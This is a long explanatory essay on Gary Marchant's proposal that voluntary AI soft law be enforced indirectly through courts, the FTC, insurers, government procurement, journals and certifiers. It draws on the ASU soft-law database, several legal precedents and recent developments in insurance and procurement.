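# Gary Marchant's proposal for the indirect enforcement of AI soft law

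## What did Marchant propose, and what did the database of AI soft law show?

Soft law consists of guidelines, standards, codes of conduct and sets of principles that set substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce. Hard law consists of statutes and regulations, which government can enforce directly. Since 2019 Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and colleagues including Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez have argued that soft law for artificial intelligence (AI) could still bind organisations in practice through indirect enforcement. Insurers, funders, journals, business partners or courts would make compliance a condition of something an organisation needs, or penalise the organisation for not complying.

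New York City's Local Law 144 is hard law. As Marchant explains in *Regulating Machine Learning* (2023), it requires employers to carry out a bias audit before they use an algorithm in hiring, and to notify applicants. The AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published in 2019 are soft law. Forty-two countries had adopted them by 2021, Gutierrez told Carnegie Council (2021) in a podcast interview, but a company that ignores them breaks no law. In the same interview, Marchant traced soft law to international affairs, where states relied on softer commitments because no legislature or police force can impose rules on them.

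### Why rely on rules that nobody can enforce?

Marchant attributes the reliance on soft law to the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than legislation and regulation can. Gutierrez told Carnegie Council that a technology needs money and ideas, whereas a statute needs legislators to agree, an executive to sign and the affected interests to accept it. Marchant was convinced by the example of nanotechnology. At an off-the-record meeting around 2006, every US federal agency present expected to depend mainly on soft law and existing regulation for about a decade, because new regulations required definitions and measurement methods that did not yet exist. When he wrote *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* for Carnegie Council (2021), the United States still had no hard law specific to nanotechnology.

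Marchant (2019) had applied the same reasoning to AI that January in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. He pointed out that AI is used across many industries and therefore falls under many agencies' jurisdictions, while no agency was responsible for some of its risks, such as technological unemployment and biased algorithms. He thought AI's development was too uncertain for rules written in advance, and that governments competing with one another were reluctant to slow their own industries. He expected "sporadic piecemeal" regulation over the next few years and nothing comprehensive for some time, unless a disaster provoked a drastic and poorly suited response. He considered soft law a second-best solution, but anyone could adopt it quickly, revise it, try several versions at once and apply it across borders.

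The forecast still holds for the United States. *Private Standards as Liability Shields*, a later law review article on what the states should do, still assumes that the federal government is not regulating AI. The forecast has been less accurate elsewhere. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation, describes a move from soft law to binding rules "at an unprecedented pace". The European Union has enacted its AI Act, and the European Commission can now fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (*The EU can now inspect AI models*, August 2026). Marchant's forecast covered only the near term, so the Act hardly refutes him, but it does weaken any claim that soft law must be the default everywhere. He also expected the European rules to rely on codes of conduct and industry standards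 for lower-risk uses, so some soft law remains within the binding rules.

### How indirect enforcement is supposed to work

In the 2019 paper, Marchant acknowledged several problems with soft law. The "good guys" comply but the "bad guys" do not, the wording is often too vague to measure compliance, and some firms use a published code as whitewash. Nothing obliges developers or users of AI to follow soft law, and Marchant attributed most of these problems to this lack of enforcement, which he called its "Achilles' heel".

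Marchant's remedy keeps the rules voluntary but adds consequences for organisations that ignore them. For example, a code of conduct for AI research has no legal force, so a laboratory can ignore it without penalty. If a funder writes the code into the terms of a research grant, the laboratory can still ignore it but forfeits the money. The funder needs no new statute and can substitute a better code the next year, which preserves the speed that made soft law attractive. The same reasoning applies to anyone who controls insurance cover, contracts, publication or legal exposure. However, a laboratory with other sources of money can turn down the grant, and the condition has little effect if the funder never checks compliance.

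Marchant's list of enforcers also includes courts and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. Government by definition cannot directly enforce soft law, so the courts and the FTC would instead enforce the US law against deceptive business practices. If a company publicly commits to a code of conduct and then breaks it, the FTC can take action against the company for deception. The agency could not bring that charge against a company that never made the commitment.

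Voluntary standards can also be enforced indirectly through personal injury suits. The court asks whether the defendant met the standard of care, the level of caution that negligence law expects of a reasonable person or firm in the circumstances. To show that a firm did not, a claimant may offer evidence that it departed from a well-known technical standard, such as one issued by the engineers' association IEEE. The court is still applying negligence law, with the voluntary standard as evidence. Marchant called both routes "quasi-enforcement". A deception charge depends on the firm's public commitment, but a claimant can cite a standard against a firm that never committed to it.

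Linna (2021), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Legal Services*, sets out the full list of mechanisms that Gutierrez and Marchant identified. The internal ones are corporate boards, ethics committees, ethics officers and ombudspersons. To these the 2019 paper adds universities, which could make compliance part of the annual evaluation of staff or hand the job to a research oversight committee. The external mechanisms work on different needs:

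| External mechanism | What depends on compliance |
|---|---|
| Liability insurers | Cover against claims |
| Grantors and funding agencies | Research money |
| Professional journals | Publication |
| Supply chains | Contracts with business partners |
| Auditing, certification and labelling | A certificate or label to show to others |
| Professional societies and trade associations | Membership and standing |
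| Monitoring by non-governmental organisations; market forces | Reputation and sales |
| FTC enforcement | Exposure to a charge of deception |
| Liability | Damages in court |

Neither list includes government purchasing, though it later became one of the more discussed routes. It entered the project through two works. One was an article by Lavi Ben Dor and Cary Coglianese in a special issue whose contents appear in Technology and Society's *Access Volume 2, Issue 4, 2021* (2021). The other was Gutierrez and Marchant's *Procurement in AI Soft Law Governance Programs*, a spreadsheet of every relevant statement in the database.

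### The project and who paid for it

The idea is older than Marchant's work on AI. Marchant (2014), in *'Soft Law' Mechanisms for Nanotechnology*, found that few companies had joined voluntary risk programs for nanomaterials, and suggested liability and insurance as ways to get more to join. The 2019 paper applied the suggestion to AI and listed more enforcers.

A larger project followed, with money from the Charles Koch Foundation. Arizona State University's grant records show $460,000 for *Advancing Soft Law Governance for Artificial Intelligence*, which ran from September 2019 to June 2022, and $430,000 for *Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence Phase 2*, which ran from January 2023 to August 2024. ASU News' *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law* (2021) describes the purpose as investigating soft law as an alternative to traditional frameworks that "can hinder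 innovation". The funder and the researchers evidently started from similar sympathies, and two staff members of the Charles Koch Institute contributed an article to the project's final collection. This is a reason for some caution about the project's general enthusiasm for soft law, but less of a reason to distrust the database, whose best-known finding is unflattering to soft law.

The researchers first studied past uses of soft law. The Fall 2020 issue of *Jurimetrics*, a law and technology journal, carried case studies of soft law in nanotechnology, the life sciences, environmental technology, and information and communication technology. For example, *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors* (Thierer, 2020) covered domain names, content oversight, privacy and cybersecurity. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas, 2020)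 then drew lessons from all four fields. Marchant later described the record as mixed, with some successes and many failures.

The database of current AI soft law programs came out in 2021. That December, Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) introduced a collection of articles on future designs for such programs. The collection grew out of two workshops held in 2020 and covered topics including insurance, review boards and international standards. Marchant was already using the label "Soft Law 2.0" in mid-2021, and it became the title of the project's fullest statement, an article by Marchant and Gutierrez (2023) in the *Minnesota Journal of Law, Science & Technology*.

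### What the database contains

The database came from a scoping review, which maps what exists in a field without testing whether any of it works. To be included, a program had to fit the definition of soft law, address the governance or management of AI methods or applications, and have been published by 31 December 2019. Gutierrez and Marchant reported in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* that the review found 634 programs, the earliest from 2001. The team described each program by 14 variables and labelled its text under 15 themes and their 78 sub-themes, for a total of 107 fields.

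The database counts each published instrument as one program, so a single company's page of principles counts as much as the OECD's. The researchers worked mainly from English sources and used Google Translate for some others. They found programs from more than 60 countries and regions, "from Argentina to the Vatican". About 54% came from the United States, Europe or international organisations, which may partly reflect the language of the search.

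The programs were also very young. Only 20 date from before 2015, and about 90% appeared between 2017 and 2019, so most of them had existed for less than three years when the count closed. *Soft law 2.0*, a summary of the project on the OECD's AI policy website, gives the breakdown by type:

| Type of program | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation or strategy | 344 | 54.3% |
| Principles | 158 | 24.9% |
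| Standards | 60 | 9.5% |
| Professional guidelines or codes of conduct | 23 | 3.6% |
| Partnerships | 21 | 3.3% |
| Certification or voluntary program | 16 | 2.5% |
| Voluntary moratorium or ban | 12 | 1.9% |

Recommendations, strategies and principles account for 502 of the 634 programs. An insurer or funder that wants to impose a condition needs something it can check, and standards and certification programs are easier to check than a declaration that AI should be fair. Those two types make up 76 programs, or 12%. Some of the other types may be checkable too, but on these figures most of the soft law that existed in 2019 was poorly suited to indirect enforcement.

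The researchers had not expected to find governments so prominent. The public sector created 36% of programs according to the Brookings announcement and "approximately one-third" according to the OECD summary, while Gutierrez, speaking from memory in the podcast, said "40-something percent". The 36% figure is the most precise and fits the OECD summary. In all three accounts, governments led more programs than any other kind of organisation.

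Who produced the programs varied by region. In the United States, governments acting alone produced 24% of programs and companies acting alone produced 23%. In Europe, governments produced 51% alone and took part in about 81% in total, while companies acting alone produced barely 1%. Soft law therefore includes much more than the industry self-regulation its critics often picture.

### The 31% finding

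Only 31% of the programs in the database, about 197, publicly disclosed any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Marchant has repeatedly cited this figure, which is the main empirical support for his claim that AI soft law had plenty of principles but too little follow-through.

The true share of programs with enforcement mechanisms could be higher, because the team looked for public disclosure, and Gutierrez acknowledged to Carnegie Council that some programs may have had unpublished mechanisms. A disclosed mechanism may also have had no effect. The researchers recorded whether a program mentioned an ethics committee or an audit, for example, but did not measure whether anyone's conduct changed. The count stops at the end of 2019. Gutierrez guessed in July 2021 that another 200 programs might have appeared since, and the database does not cover the years when generative AI came into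 general use.

Gutierrez (2021), in *Transitioning From Ideas to Action*, examined the mechanisms that the programs did disclose. The project classifies them as levers (actions an organisation can take to carry out a program) or roles (the people or bodies who see that it happens), and as internal or external, depending on whether they use the organisation's own resources or independent third parties. For example, training employees is an internal lever, and verification by an outside auditor is an external lever. An employee who champions the program fills an internal role, while a committee of outsiders who supervise it fills an external role.

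Much of this grid consists of measures an organisation applies to itself, so the 31% measures something rather different from the indirect enforcement Marchant proposed in 2019. A program that names a champion and a training course counts among the 31%, even if no outsider would ever penalise a breach. A technical standard with no mechanism of its own falls among the other 69%, though a court might treat it as evidence of reasonable care. The finding is good evidence that the drafters of AI soft law gave little thought to implementation, but much weaker evidence of how many programs an outside body was enforcing or could enforce.

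### Incentives and Soft Law 2.0

Organisations also need a reason to adopt these mechanisms, and Gutierrez drew three incentives from the project's historical case studies. First, some organisations follow government soft law because they expect hard law if they do not. Second, some industries write their own programs to prevent hard law, as video game publishers did when they created the Entertainment Software Rating Board to avoid labelling rules from Congress. The third incentive is self-interest, since compliance improves a firm's reputation, gives it some protection in litigation, or gets it something it wants. The OECD summary includes insurance cover, grant funding and publication in leading journals under self-interest.

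The first two incentives depend on a believable prospect of hard law, so they are weak for a company that agrees with Marchant that Congress will not act. Narrower threats can still work, as the video game case suggests, and European companies have had more reason to expect hard law. But where legislation looks remote, compliance has to depend mostly on self-interest, which indirect enforcement is in effect an attempt to create.

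The resulting design principle, Soft Law 2.0, is that the drafters of a program should decide at the outset why anyone would comply and how an organisation could demonstrate compliance, for example through third-party certification or monitoring. In his 2021 essay for Carnegie Council, Marchant named credible indirect enforcement and a perception of legitimacy as the two things that made soft law more effective. He gave stem cell research as a case with both, because leading journals require authors to show that they follow agreed standards.

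He also conceded that AI is a harder case. Guidelines work best when firms gain from following them, such as when a shared standard makes their products compatible. But following some provisions of AI guidelines would cost firms money. His example was a company giving up profitable ways to manipulate people. In such cases, the outside penalty has to exceed the profit the company would give up.

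## How could courts and insurers make voluntary standards costly to ignore?

An insurer has reason to care whether a customer follows a voluntary standard only if ignoring it could lead to a legal claim against the customer. In the United States, most such claims would be for negligence. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

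### Where a standard enters a negligence case

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. A voluntary standard recommends that a pharmacist check every answer about doses before it goes out. The company skips the check to save money, the chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the right dose, and the patient ends up in hospital.

Even without the standard, a court would probably find a duty, because a company that advises strangers about medicines can foresee that bad advice will hurt them. The standard matters when the jury considers breach and must decide what a reasonable company would have done. The patient's expert witness can point out that specialists had already identified the risk and agreed on a practical precaution. This is only evidence, and the jury may still decide that the check was excessive. A company that breaks a safety statute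 is in a worse position, because in many states the violation settles the question of breach.

To prove causation, the patient must show that a pharmacist would probably have caught the error. If the company had also ignored a clause about record-keeping, this would not help the patient's case. Damage is easy to prove here because the patient suffered a physical injury. But much AI soft law concerns fairness, transparency and privacy, and negligence law seldom compensates people for an unexplained decision or a purely financial loss. Liability can therefore help enforce only some of the standards' provisions.

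The standard also has to be specific. Marchant suggested in a 2021 essay for Carnegie Council that courts can hold companies liable for ignoring principles well established in an industry, but a jury would learn nothing about pharmacists from a principle that AI should be safe. Competing standards are also a problem, because a defendant can point to whichever one it followed. Marchant told Carnegie Council (2021) that a nanotechnology company faced about eight different standards for risk management.

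Marchant bases his prediction for AI on how courts treat standards for other products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed negligence and product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots. The ruling dealt with whether the company owed a duty and whether its app counted as a product, and did not depend on a published AI standard.

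### Following the standard is not a complete defence

The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in 1928 when a gale sank the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed weather warnings that would have sent them into harbour. Few tug owners supplied radios, and the owners argued that they had done what everyone else did. Judge Learned Hand still held them liable, writing that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

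The chatbot company therefore cannot excuse itself by showing that its competitors skip the pharmacist too. But the rule also limits how much compliance protects a company, because if an industry's own standard is weak, a court can find that a reasonable company would have done more. Compliance still helps. Marchant wrote in *Nanotechnology, Soft Law, Tort Liability and Insurance*, a blog post about his 2014 article, that a company that joined a voluntary program has "a credible story to tell jurors", even if the precautions failed.

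Legislators can make compliance with a voluntary standard a legal defence rather than just helpful evidence. In 2018, Ohio gave businesses a defence against tort claims over data breaches if their security programs reasonably conform to a recognised framework. For AI, the framework usually suggested for this role is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

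Texas adopted a narrower version in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026. The Act prohibits a short list of uses, and only the state attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The defence covers only penalties under the Act, so it would not help the chatbot company if the injured patient sued.

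Colorado's 2024 AI Act also contained a defence for companies that followed the NIST framework and fixed their violations, but the Act never took effect. The state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026 and set a new compliance date of 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). Companies still do not know what enforcement to expect after that date. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the attorney general had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which does not bind future enforcement.

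### Broken promises and the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can act even if no injured person sues. It has to show that a company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. If the chatbot company advertises that it follows the pharmacist standard but skips the check, the advertisement is deceptive.

The FTC has already used a voluntary code in this way. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. One charge was that Google claimed to follow the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry body, but did not disclose its practices as the code required. But Google paid a penalty only because it was under a 2011 FTC order. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, so a first offender often faces little more than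 an order to stop.

This route reaches only companies that have made a promise, so it may also encourage vaguer promises. The FTC could not easily prove that a company's claim to be "committed to responsible AI" is false. To address this, Marchant proposes designing the soft law so that joining it creates an enforceable public commitment. That works if something else makes companies join, such as a customer or an insurer that demands it. The FTC can also act against unfair practices when a company has made no promise, but it must then prove substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs.

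In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review past orders and seek to set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December, the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. The Rytr case concerned what customers might do with a tool, but the FTC kept pursuing companies for false claims about their own products. In August 2025 it finalised an order against Workado, which had advertised an AI-text detector as 98% accurate, although testing showed 53% accuracy on general content. Marchant's proposed use of the FTC depends on cases about false claims, so the policy change has damaged it less than it might seem.

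### How an insurer enforces a standard

Liability becomes a regular cost when a company insures against it. In the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue explain that an insurer starts with a long application form and may send someone to inspect. The chatbot company might have to state on the form whether a pharmacist checks its answers about doses, and it could support its reply with a certificate from an outside auditor.

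The insurer can then charge less if the answer is yes, or make the check a condition of cover. It can also insure the company's other activities but exclude injuries from wrong doses, or refuse to insure the company at all. Marchant summarised the message as "We won't cover your liability unless you do this."

Checking every answer would be expensive, so insurers often accept what a company writes on the form and investigate only when it makes a claim. If the company lied about the pharmacist and the insurer relied on the lie, the insurer can cancel the policy and refuse to pay. Companies that understand this have a reason to tell the truth, although some will lie anyway.

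### A worked example

The figures below are invented. In them, the pharmacist costs the chatbot company $60,000 a year, a serious injury leads to $5 million in damages, and the insurer adds 30% to expected claims for its expenses and profit.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious injury in a year | 4% | 2% |
| Chance that the claimant wins | 70% | 40% |
| Expected liability | $140,000 | $40,000 |
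| Annual premium | $182,000 | $52,000 |

Expected liability is the chance of an injury times the chance that the claimant wins times the damages. Without the check, this is 0.04 × 0.70 × $5 million, or $140,000. The check lowers the premium by $130,000 and costs $60,000, so the company gains $70,000 a year by following the standard.

The standard accounts for half of the reduction. If nobody had published it, the claimant might win half the time whether or not the company employed a pharmacist. The premiums would then be $130,000 without a pharmacist and $65,000 with one, and the saving of $65,000 would barely cover the pharmacist's pay. The standard doubles that saving by making a company without a pharmacist easier to sue and a company with one easier to defend.

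The result depends on the insurer knowing which companies do the check. If it cannot tell and half its customers do the check, it has to charge everyone about $117,000, and the careful company gets nothing back for the $60,000 it spends. The discount in the example is also unusually large. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that car insurers often give a 20% discount to drivers who install Lojack, a device for tracing stolen cars. Taking 20% off $182,000 would save $36,400, which would not pay for the pharmacist.

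### Did this work for nanotechnology?

Marchant's main precedent is nanotechnology. He told Carnegie Council that insurers imposed requirements before government agencies were ready to regulate, and that this had a "huge impact" on the way many companies handled the technology.

Marchant's 2019 paper states that some insurers had made risk management a condition of nanotechnology cover, citing his 2014 article. His earlier writing does not support so strong a claim. The abstract of the 2014 article says only that insurers "may provide additional pressure", and the blog post argued that they "should insist" on voluntary risk programs, which few companies had joined. Some insurers may well have set such a condition, but in 2014 Marchant was mostly recommending the practice.

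*AI Insurance* (Tournas and Bowman, 2021) gives a fuller history of how insurers responded to nanotechnology. Munich Re, Swiss Re and Lloyd's of London published reports on it between 2002 and 2009, largely because they feared a repeat of the mass litigation over asbestos. But insurers mostly kept their existing policies, with small changes. One exception was Lexington Insurance, part of AIG, which in 2010 launched NanoShield, a policy for manufacturers of nanomaterials. Lexington seems to have since withdrawn it, perhaps because nobody needed it. Tournas and Bowman knew of no significant public claims for harm to health.

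Tournas and Bowman still conclude that insurers can act as "quasi-regulators" of AI. Both worked at Arizona State University and were funded by the same Koch grant as Marchant, so they had no obvious motive to play down the nanotechnology precedent. Their account suggests that insurers studied nanotechnology closely but changed little because they received few claims. AI insurers have a stronger reason to act, because AI has already caused losses.

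Tournas and Bowman also point out that insurance was not represented in the project's database. This suggests that insurers were not publishing AI codes of their own. But the database covers only published programs, so it would miss insurers' conditions, which are usually in private contracts.

### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurer that demands precautions may only be restoring the caution that its policy removed. To strengthen soft law, it has to make customers more careful than they would have been without insurance.

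Ben-Shahar and Logue believe that insurers often achieve this. Insurers see claims from many companies, so they know more than any single customer about which precautions work. They also keep the savings when an accident does not happen. Car insurers fund an institute that rates vehicles in crash tests, and there is some direct evidence that workplaces became safer when insurers tied premiums to each employer's injury record. In *Insuring AI*, Lior applied the idea to AI and argued that AI liability policy must include insurance as a way to steer companies' behaviour.

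The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are much more sceptical. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites them for cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win market share, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. It also cites research on insurance against discrimination claims, where insurers mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits and did little to improve the workplace. This is a serious problem for Marchant's proposal, because insurers want fewer successful claims, and customers can sometimes achieve that with good paperwork and good lawyers.

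Competition on price makes the problem worse. If one insurer requires the pharmacist and another does not, a company that thinks an accident unlikely will choose whichever policy costs less overall. The stricter insurer can compete only if it has data showing how much the precaution reduces claims. Insurers usually estimate risk from past losses, but an AI product may change several times before enough claims accumulate. *E/Insuring the AI Age* (Lior, 2025), an empirical study of AI liability policies, describes insurers as still grappling with the technology.

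Catastrophic losses are harder still because, according to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payment for any single claim. An AI developer's insurer would therefore bear little of the cost of a disaster and gain little by preventing one. Trout still thinks insurers could do the most good with catastrophes, since an insurer with billions at stake cannot wait for data and has to investigate in advance.

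Trout proposes legally requiring the major AI developers to buy catastrophe cover, preferably from a specialised insurer that they own jointly. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and so has a commercial interest in the subject, although the company did not fund the research. The requirement might make insurance work for the largest risks, but it conflicts with Marchant's approach because it is hard law, and soft law was supposed to make legislation unnecessary.

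### Exclusions and dedicated AI cover since 2025

When Trout wrote in December 2025, brokers generally expected ordinary policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, even though few policies mentioned AI. Trout warned that this could change quickly if insurers began to exclude AI on a large scale.

ISO, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, made exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026 for general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury and property damage (Recamara, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*). By August there were 2,369 records of such exclusions in force, and no insurer offered replacement coverage on forms filed with state regulators (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). The count does not show what share of the market has the exclusion.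 By November, exclusions were also spreading through policies that cover professional mistakes (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*).

A blanket exclusion costs an insurer less than finding out which customers follow which standards. But it treats careful and careless customers alike, so no company earns a lower premium by hiring the pharmacist. The chatbot company would then face the liability alone. If it can pay $5 million in damages, the check still reduces its expected losses by $100,000 a year, for a net gain of $60,000. If it has only $1 million to lose, the check saves it just $20,000 a year, which is less than the check costs, so it would do better financially to skip the check and risk bankruptcy. Exclusions therefore leave the incentive weakest for small companies, which are also the least likely to have their own safety experts.

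John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad AI exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think the worry about cover is exaggerated. They expect AI-specific policies, which are still rare, to grow as cyber insurance did, which also started small and became a US business worth $16.6 billion. Abraham also doubts that insurers make their customers safer, which is consistent with this forecast because insurers can sell plenty of cover without improving anyone's conduct.

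Some of the new policies do come with conditions. The closest match to Marchant's idea is Trout's employer, which launched publicly in 2025. It publishes a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and combines insurance with audits against that standard. Armilla, which sells AI cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's, instead assesses a model's performance and pays if it later deteriorates. A customer can satisfy Armilla without following any published code. Cyber insurance is a mixed precedent for both companies. Trout also cites research in which cyber insurers hired lawyers who helped clients hide damaging findings after a breach.

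## How could government buyers, journals, funders and certifiers require compliance?

A company without insurance may still want to sell to the government, publish its research, win a grant or display a certificate. Government buyers, journals, funders and certifiers can require the company to comply with soft law first, and can do so before anyone gets hurt or sues.

### From tender to remedy

Suppose a public hospital wants to buy the medicines chatbot from the earlier example and wants a pharmacist to check every answer about doses, as the voluntary standard recommends. The hospital can include this check in its tender, the document that invites companies to bid. If the check is a minimum requirement, the hospital rejects any bid without it. If the check only adds points to a bid's score, a company can omit it and still win with a lower price.

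The winner's promise then has to go into the contract. A clause about "good practice" would give the hospital little to enforce, so a careful drafter names the standard, its version and the records the supplier must keep. The hospital also needs a right to inspect those records. Each month it could compare a sample of the chatbot's answers with the pharmacist's log. If unchecked answers went out, the hospital could set a deadline for fixing the problem or withhold payment. It could also end the contract and claim its losses, though that threat is weak if the hospital has no other chatbot ready.

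The recommendation is now a contractual duty that a court would enforce, though it remains soft law for companies that do not sell to the hospital. Buyers can also follow a standard written for them, IEEE 3119-2025, which according to Neural Horizons' *The Procurement Blindfold* covers the purchase of AI from defining the problem to negotiating the contract.

### Are governments using this power?

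Gutierrez looked for evidence in the project's database and published the results in *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (The Regulatory Review, 2022). Only 44 of the 634 programs (7%) mentioned procurement. Those 44 contained 86 relevant statements, of which governments wrote 48% alone and another 40% jointly with other organisations.

Gutierrez classed 72% of the statements as internal, meaning that they guided people within the issuing body's own sphere of influence. Another 22% addressed outsiders, and 6% addressed both. Internal statements can still affect suppliers, because an agency has to instruct its own buyers before it can demand anything of a supplier. For example, the UK government and the World Economic Forum told public bodies to require open licensing terms, which vendors have to accept, so that the public bodies would not become dependent on one vendor. The statements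 to outsiders include advice to governments from non-profits, which have no purchasing power to back it.

Gutierrez found that 66% of the statements suggested ways to improve how governments buy AI, such as testing a tool throughout its life. 30% called for new or better soft law, 27% concerned rights and 17% aimed to speed up the technology. Some statements counted in more than one category. France wanted its purchases to "support European industries". No category covers requiring suppliers to follow an existing code, so the analysis cannot show how often governments did this.

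### Can a contract do a regulator's job?

Ben Dor and Coglianese (2021) argue in *Procurement as AI Governance* that if governments demand transparent and ethical AI, their suppliers will have to adapt, and better practices could then spread through the industry. Whether they spread probably depends on the requirement. If a company has to redesign its chatbot to satisfy a hospital, it may sell the improved version to everyone, because maintaining two versions is expensive. But if the hospital requires a pharmacist to check each answer, the company could easily provide the check to that hospital alone, since it would have to pay for the pharmacist's time on every answer.

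Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor who specialises in public procurement, is much less hopeful about regulating AI by contract. In *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* (2025), he argues that governments cannot regulate AI effectively through procurement without enough skilled staff. The UN working group had found that public buyers have little time to question what vendors tell them, and Britain's National Audit Office had reported that government has too few people with digital commercial skills. Sanchez-Graells also considers the EU's model contract clauses inadequate. He would prefer slower adoption and a dedicated authority to oversee the public sector's use of AI.

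This criticism applies to some requirements more than others. A hospital administrator can compare the chatbot's answers with a pharmacist's log, but enforcing a clause that requires the chatbot to treat all patients fairly would take someone who can design a test for bias and argue with the vendor about the results.

*Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024), an interview study of city employees, identified five types of challenge that they face in dealing with colleagues, vendors and the public. Some AI may also bypass the usual tender, a problem that Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* raises. For example, if a vendor added an AI feature to software that a city already uses, the city would have no bid to reject.

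### What the US government demands from AI suppliers

The US federal government is a large enough buyer to impose terms on its suppliers, and in 2026 it tried to do so for AI. In March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, published a draft clause that would have required contractors to disclose the AI systems they used in their work, as Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) explains. The clause would also have overridden sellers' own commercial terms on AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

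After industry objected, the GSA proposed a revised clause in June on large language models that handle government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions, including written notice and a chance to fix a breach before the government ends a contract for cause, and a cap on what a contractor owes for decommissioning a system. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins described it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

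Much of this protects the government as a customer, through rules about its data and intellectual property. A July 2025 executive order is closer to Marchant's mechanism. It required agencies to include two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", in their contracts for large language models. No statute imposes those principles on AI companies, so a company that does not want federal business can ignore them. But the administration chose them to suit its own policy, and another could choose different ones.

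The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a harder case for Marchant. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to Lawfare. Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract the previous July, refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work.

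Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers. In August Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation and ruled that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering whether to seek further review.

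Anthropic's two limits resemble the self-imposed codes that Marchant counts as soft law, and the government used its purchasing power to punish the company for keeping them. Purchasing power clearly has force, but the buyer decides whether to use it for or against such codes. Even the Pentagon's leverage had limits, since Anthropic did not give in. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that while government lawyers were defending the designation in May, officials were also trying to find a way to adopt Anthropic's Mythos model.

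### Private supply chains

Private customers can impose standards in the same way. Visa, Mastercard and other card networks require shops to follow PCI DSS, a data security standard written by a private body. A shop that does not comply may have to pay penalties through its bank or may lose the ability to take cards. For legal AI, Linna suggested that companies' legal departments require law firms to follow AI principles, and that the firms require the same of their suppliers. Few buyers of AI have as much power over their suppliers as the card networks have over shops. A small law firm that dislikes a leading developer's terms will probably have to accept them.

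### Why stem cell researchers comply

In his essay for Carnegie Council, Marchant cited the stem cell standards that leading journals enforce. These come mainly from the International Society for Stem Cell Research, which published its first guidelines on embryonic stem cells in 2006. At the time, US federal money could pay only for work on cell lines created before August 2001. Private or state money therefore paid for much of the newer research, which federal grant conditions did not cover. The society's guidelines require a specialist committee to approve sensitive experiments and forbid a few, such as placing a lab-made model of an embryo in a womb. Journals can ask authors to confirm that their work met these guidelines or equivalent rules.

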